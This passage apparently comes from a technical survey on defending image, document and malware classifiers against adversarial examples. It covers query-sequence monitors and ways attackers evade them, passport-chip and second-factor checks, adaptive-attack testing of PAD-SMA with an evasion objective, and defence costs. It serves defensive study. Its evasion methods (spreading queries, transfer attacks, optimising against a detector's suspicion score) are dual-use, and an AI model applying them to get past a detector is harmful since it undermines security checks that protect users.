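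Suppose an attacker estimates a gradient by adding a random pattern u to an image, then subtracting it, then adding a new pattern v. The two changes are −2u and u + v. Random patterns with many pixels are almost at right angles to each other and have nearly the same length, so

DS ≈ −2 / (2 × √2) ≈ −0.71

Park and colleagues observed this value for NES, an attack that tests patterns in such pairs. Sun's attack on DeepSeek-OCR also used such pairs. Ordinary pictures produce widely varying values, while an attack repeatedly produces the same few. The monitor counts how often each value occurs among the last 256, and a small neural network uses those counts to decide whether an attack is under way.

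In tests with six attacks, the monitor detected between 99.4% and 100% of the attack sequences, including sequences aimed at image classifiers that were not used in its training. It was less reliable at identifying which attack was used, but an operator can block an attack without knowing that. Park and colleagues also report that the monitor was more resistant than earlier monitors to two attacks designed to evade it.

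Honest users send similar images too. Someone whose login fails will try again with the same face in the same light, and a company may email thousands of copies of one newsletter. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues argue in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that monitors that look for similar images face an unavoidable trade-off. A looser definition of "similar" catches more attacks but also stops more legitimate users.

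An attacker can also spread the queries over several accounts or a long time. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) points out that a monitor can't keep every past query in memory. A short attack might end before the monitor has enough data. Sun's 181 queries per page, for example, would not fill a window of 256 values, although that attack failed for other reasons.

Query monitoring cannot detect transfer attacks, because the attacker does all the searching on a surrogate model and sends the target a single finished image, leaving no sequence of queries to analyse. It also fails when attackers can run the scanner on their own computers without reporting queries to the vendor. Monitoring is most useful for an online service whose model has no close public equivalent.

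### Checks that don't depend on the image

The chip in a modern passport contains the holder's details and photograph, with a digital signature from the issuing country. Software can verify the signature with that country's public key, and changing even one pixel of the stored photograph makes the signature invalid. Many chips also contain a secret key that a passport reader can test but not copy, so it can detect a cloned chip.

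If a service also checks the signed photograph on a passport's chip, a forger who can fool the document detector must still obtain a genuine passport and pass as its holder, or get an altered photograph into the passport before the country signs it, as in the enrolment attacks on stored photographs. The signature shows only that the photograph hasn't changed since the passport was issued, so it can't reveal earlier alterations. The check also requires a chip reader, such as a suitable phone, so it can't help a service that accepts only uploaded scans. Payslips have no chip, so the lender would have to confirm the salary with the employer.

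For malware, a scanner can run the file in an isolated machine and record what it does. Adding data or instructions that do nothing changes the program's image but is meant to leave its behaviour unchanged, so it doesn't hide anything from this check. The attacker must also conceal the behaviour, for example by making the program wait until it is on a real computer. Ponte and colleagues left detectors that run files out of their comparison and describe their computing and deployment costs as huge. A model that classifies the recorded behaviour may also be vulnerable to adversarial examples.

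A mail filter can check whether a message came from a server the sender's domain has authorised, how old the domain is and whether earlier messages drew complaints. Altering the attached picture affects none of these checks. To pass them, a spammer would have to take over an established account or spend time building a good record. Honest new senders have no record either, so a filter can't simply block everyone without one.

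If a system also requires a second factor, such as a badge or a code from a phone, an intruder has to do more than fool the face check. If an adversarial pattern works half the time and the intruder can get a badge in one case in 100, both succeed in 0.5% of cases, assuming they are independent. They may not be, since someone who has stolen an unlocked phone may have both the victim's photographs and login codes.

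Using a physical security key as the second factor protects an account even if the visual phishing detector misses a phishing page and the victim believes it. The key ties its response to the address of the page, so a response obtained by a phishing page won't work on the real site. Codes don't have this protection, because a phishing page can ask for one and immediately use it on the real site.

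### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

An attack designed for an undefended model may fail against a defended one simply because it does not account for the defence. A fair test assumes that the attacker knows the defence, except for secrets such as encryption keys, and can adapt to it.

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi show how much this can matter with a defence called PAD-SMA. It combines adversarial training on a mixture of attacks with a second model that flags suspicious inputs. In the main tests, it treated any flagged app as malware. An attacker who knew only about the malware detector evaded the whole system in 3.32% of cases, because the second model caught almost everything else. An informed attacker can include both models in the search:

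minimise L_malware(x′) + λ · g(x′)

The first term is low when the malware detector classifies the altered app x′ as harmless. The second model's suspicion score is g, and λ balances the two goals. With this change, the evasion rate rose to 94.56% when the attacker could alter any number of features, and was still 36.34% when the attacker could alter at most ten.

A defence must also be tested against strong enough attacks. In an earlier evaluation, PAD-SMA kept an accuracy above 83% against 15 gradient attacks that had no limit on the changes they could make. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi criticise tests of this kind for using too few steps, the same settings for every defence and crude rounding of the results to yes or no. When they used up to 10,000 steps and better rounding, a version of the existing projected gradient descent attack succeeded 79.9% of the time. Much of the apparent protection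 therefore came from weak testing. The researchers altered lists of features and didn't rebuild the apps, so a real malware author might succeed less often.

Other defences have failed in a similar way. Carlini and Wagner defeated defensive distillation with a better attack, and newly trained perturbations defeated Lee's hardened logo detectors. Gibert and colleagues describe a malware detector whose weights could not be negative, so that added content could never lower the malware score. But if the network also calculates a "harmless" score and compares the two, added content can raise the harmless score instead. Later work showed that this design didn't provide the intended protection.

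Gmail's keyed scrambling of bytes better resisted an attacker who knew the method but not the key. Its protection depends on keeping the key secret, but an operator can replace the key if it leaks.

### What the defences cost

Some of these methods are impractical for a scanner that must check every file on an ordinary laptop. With random deletion, BBDnn took about three seconds per file for 100 copies. Ponte and colleagues estimate that certifying a result would require about 4,000 copies, which would take two minutes per file at the same speed. Chunk voting avoids this delay, but it lowered the accuracy of Gibert's MalConv detector on unaltered files from 97.0% to 96.1%. Another network lost about 2.5 percentage points with the same chunk size.

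The extra computation for adversarial training falls mainly on the developer. Ponte and colleagues left adversarial training out of their comparison because the fastest published method for this kind of detector took 5.7 days to make three passes over fewer than 300,000 files. The slowest took months. Their own decision trees trained in four minutes once the features had been extracted. Malware changes constantly, so a developer may have to repeat the training often.

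Some defences try to remove a perturbation before the model analyses the image. Kilany and Mahfouz note that cleaning every face image can make a system reject more genuine users, so some designs clean only the images that a detector flags. These designs leave in place any perturbation that the detector misses.

An operator can reduce false alarms by sending uncertain cases to a person. When PAD-SMA treated every suspicious app as malware, it wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless ones. When it set suspicious apps aside for further analysis, the rate among the remaining apps fell to 7.9%, but analysts had to examine 4.6% of all the apps. A company that receives 100,000 apps a day would have to review about 4,600 of them, even without any attacks.
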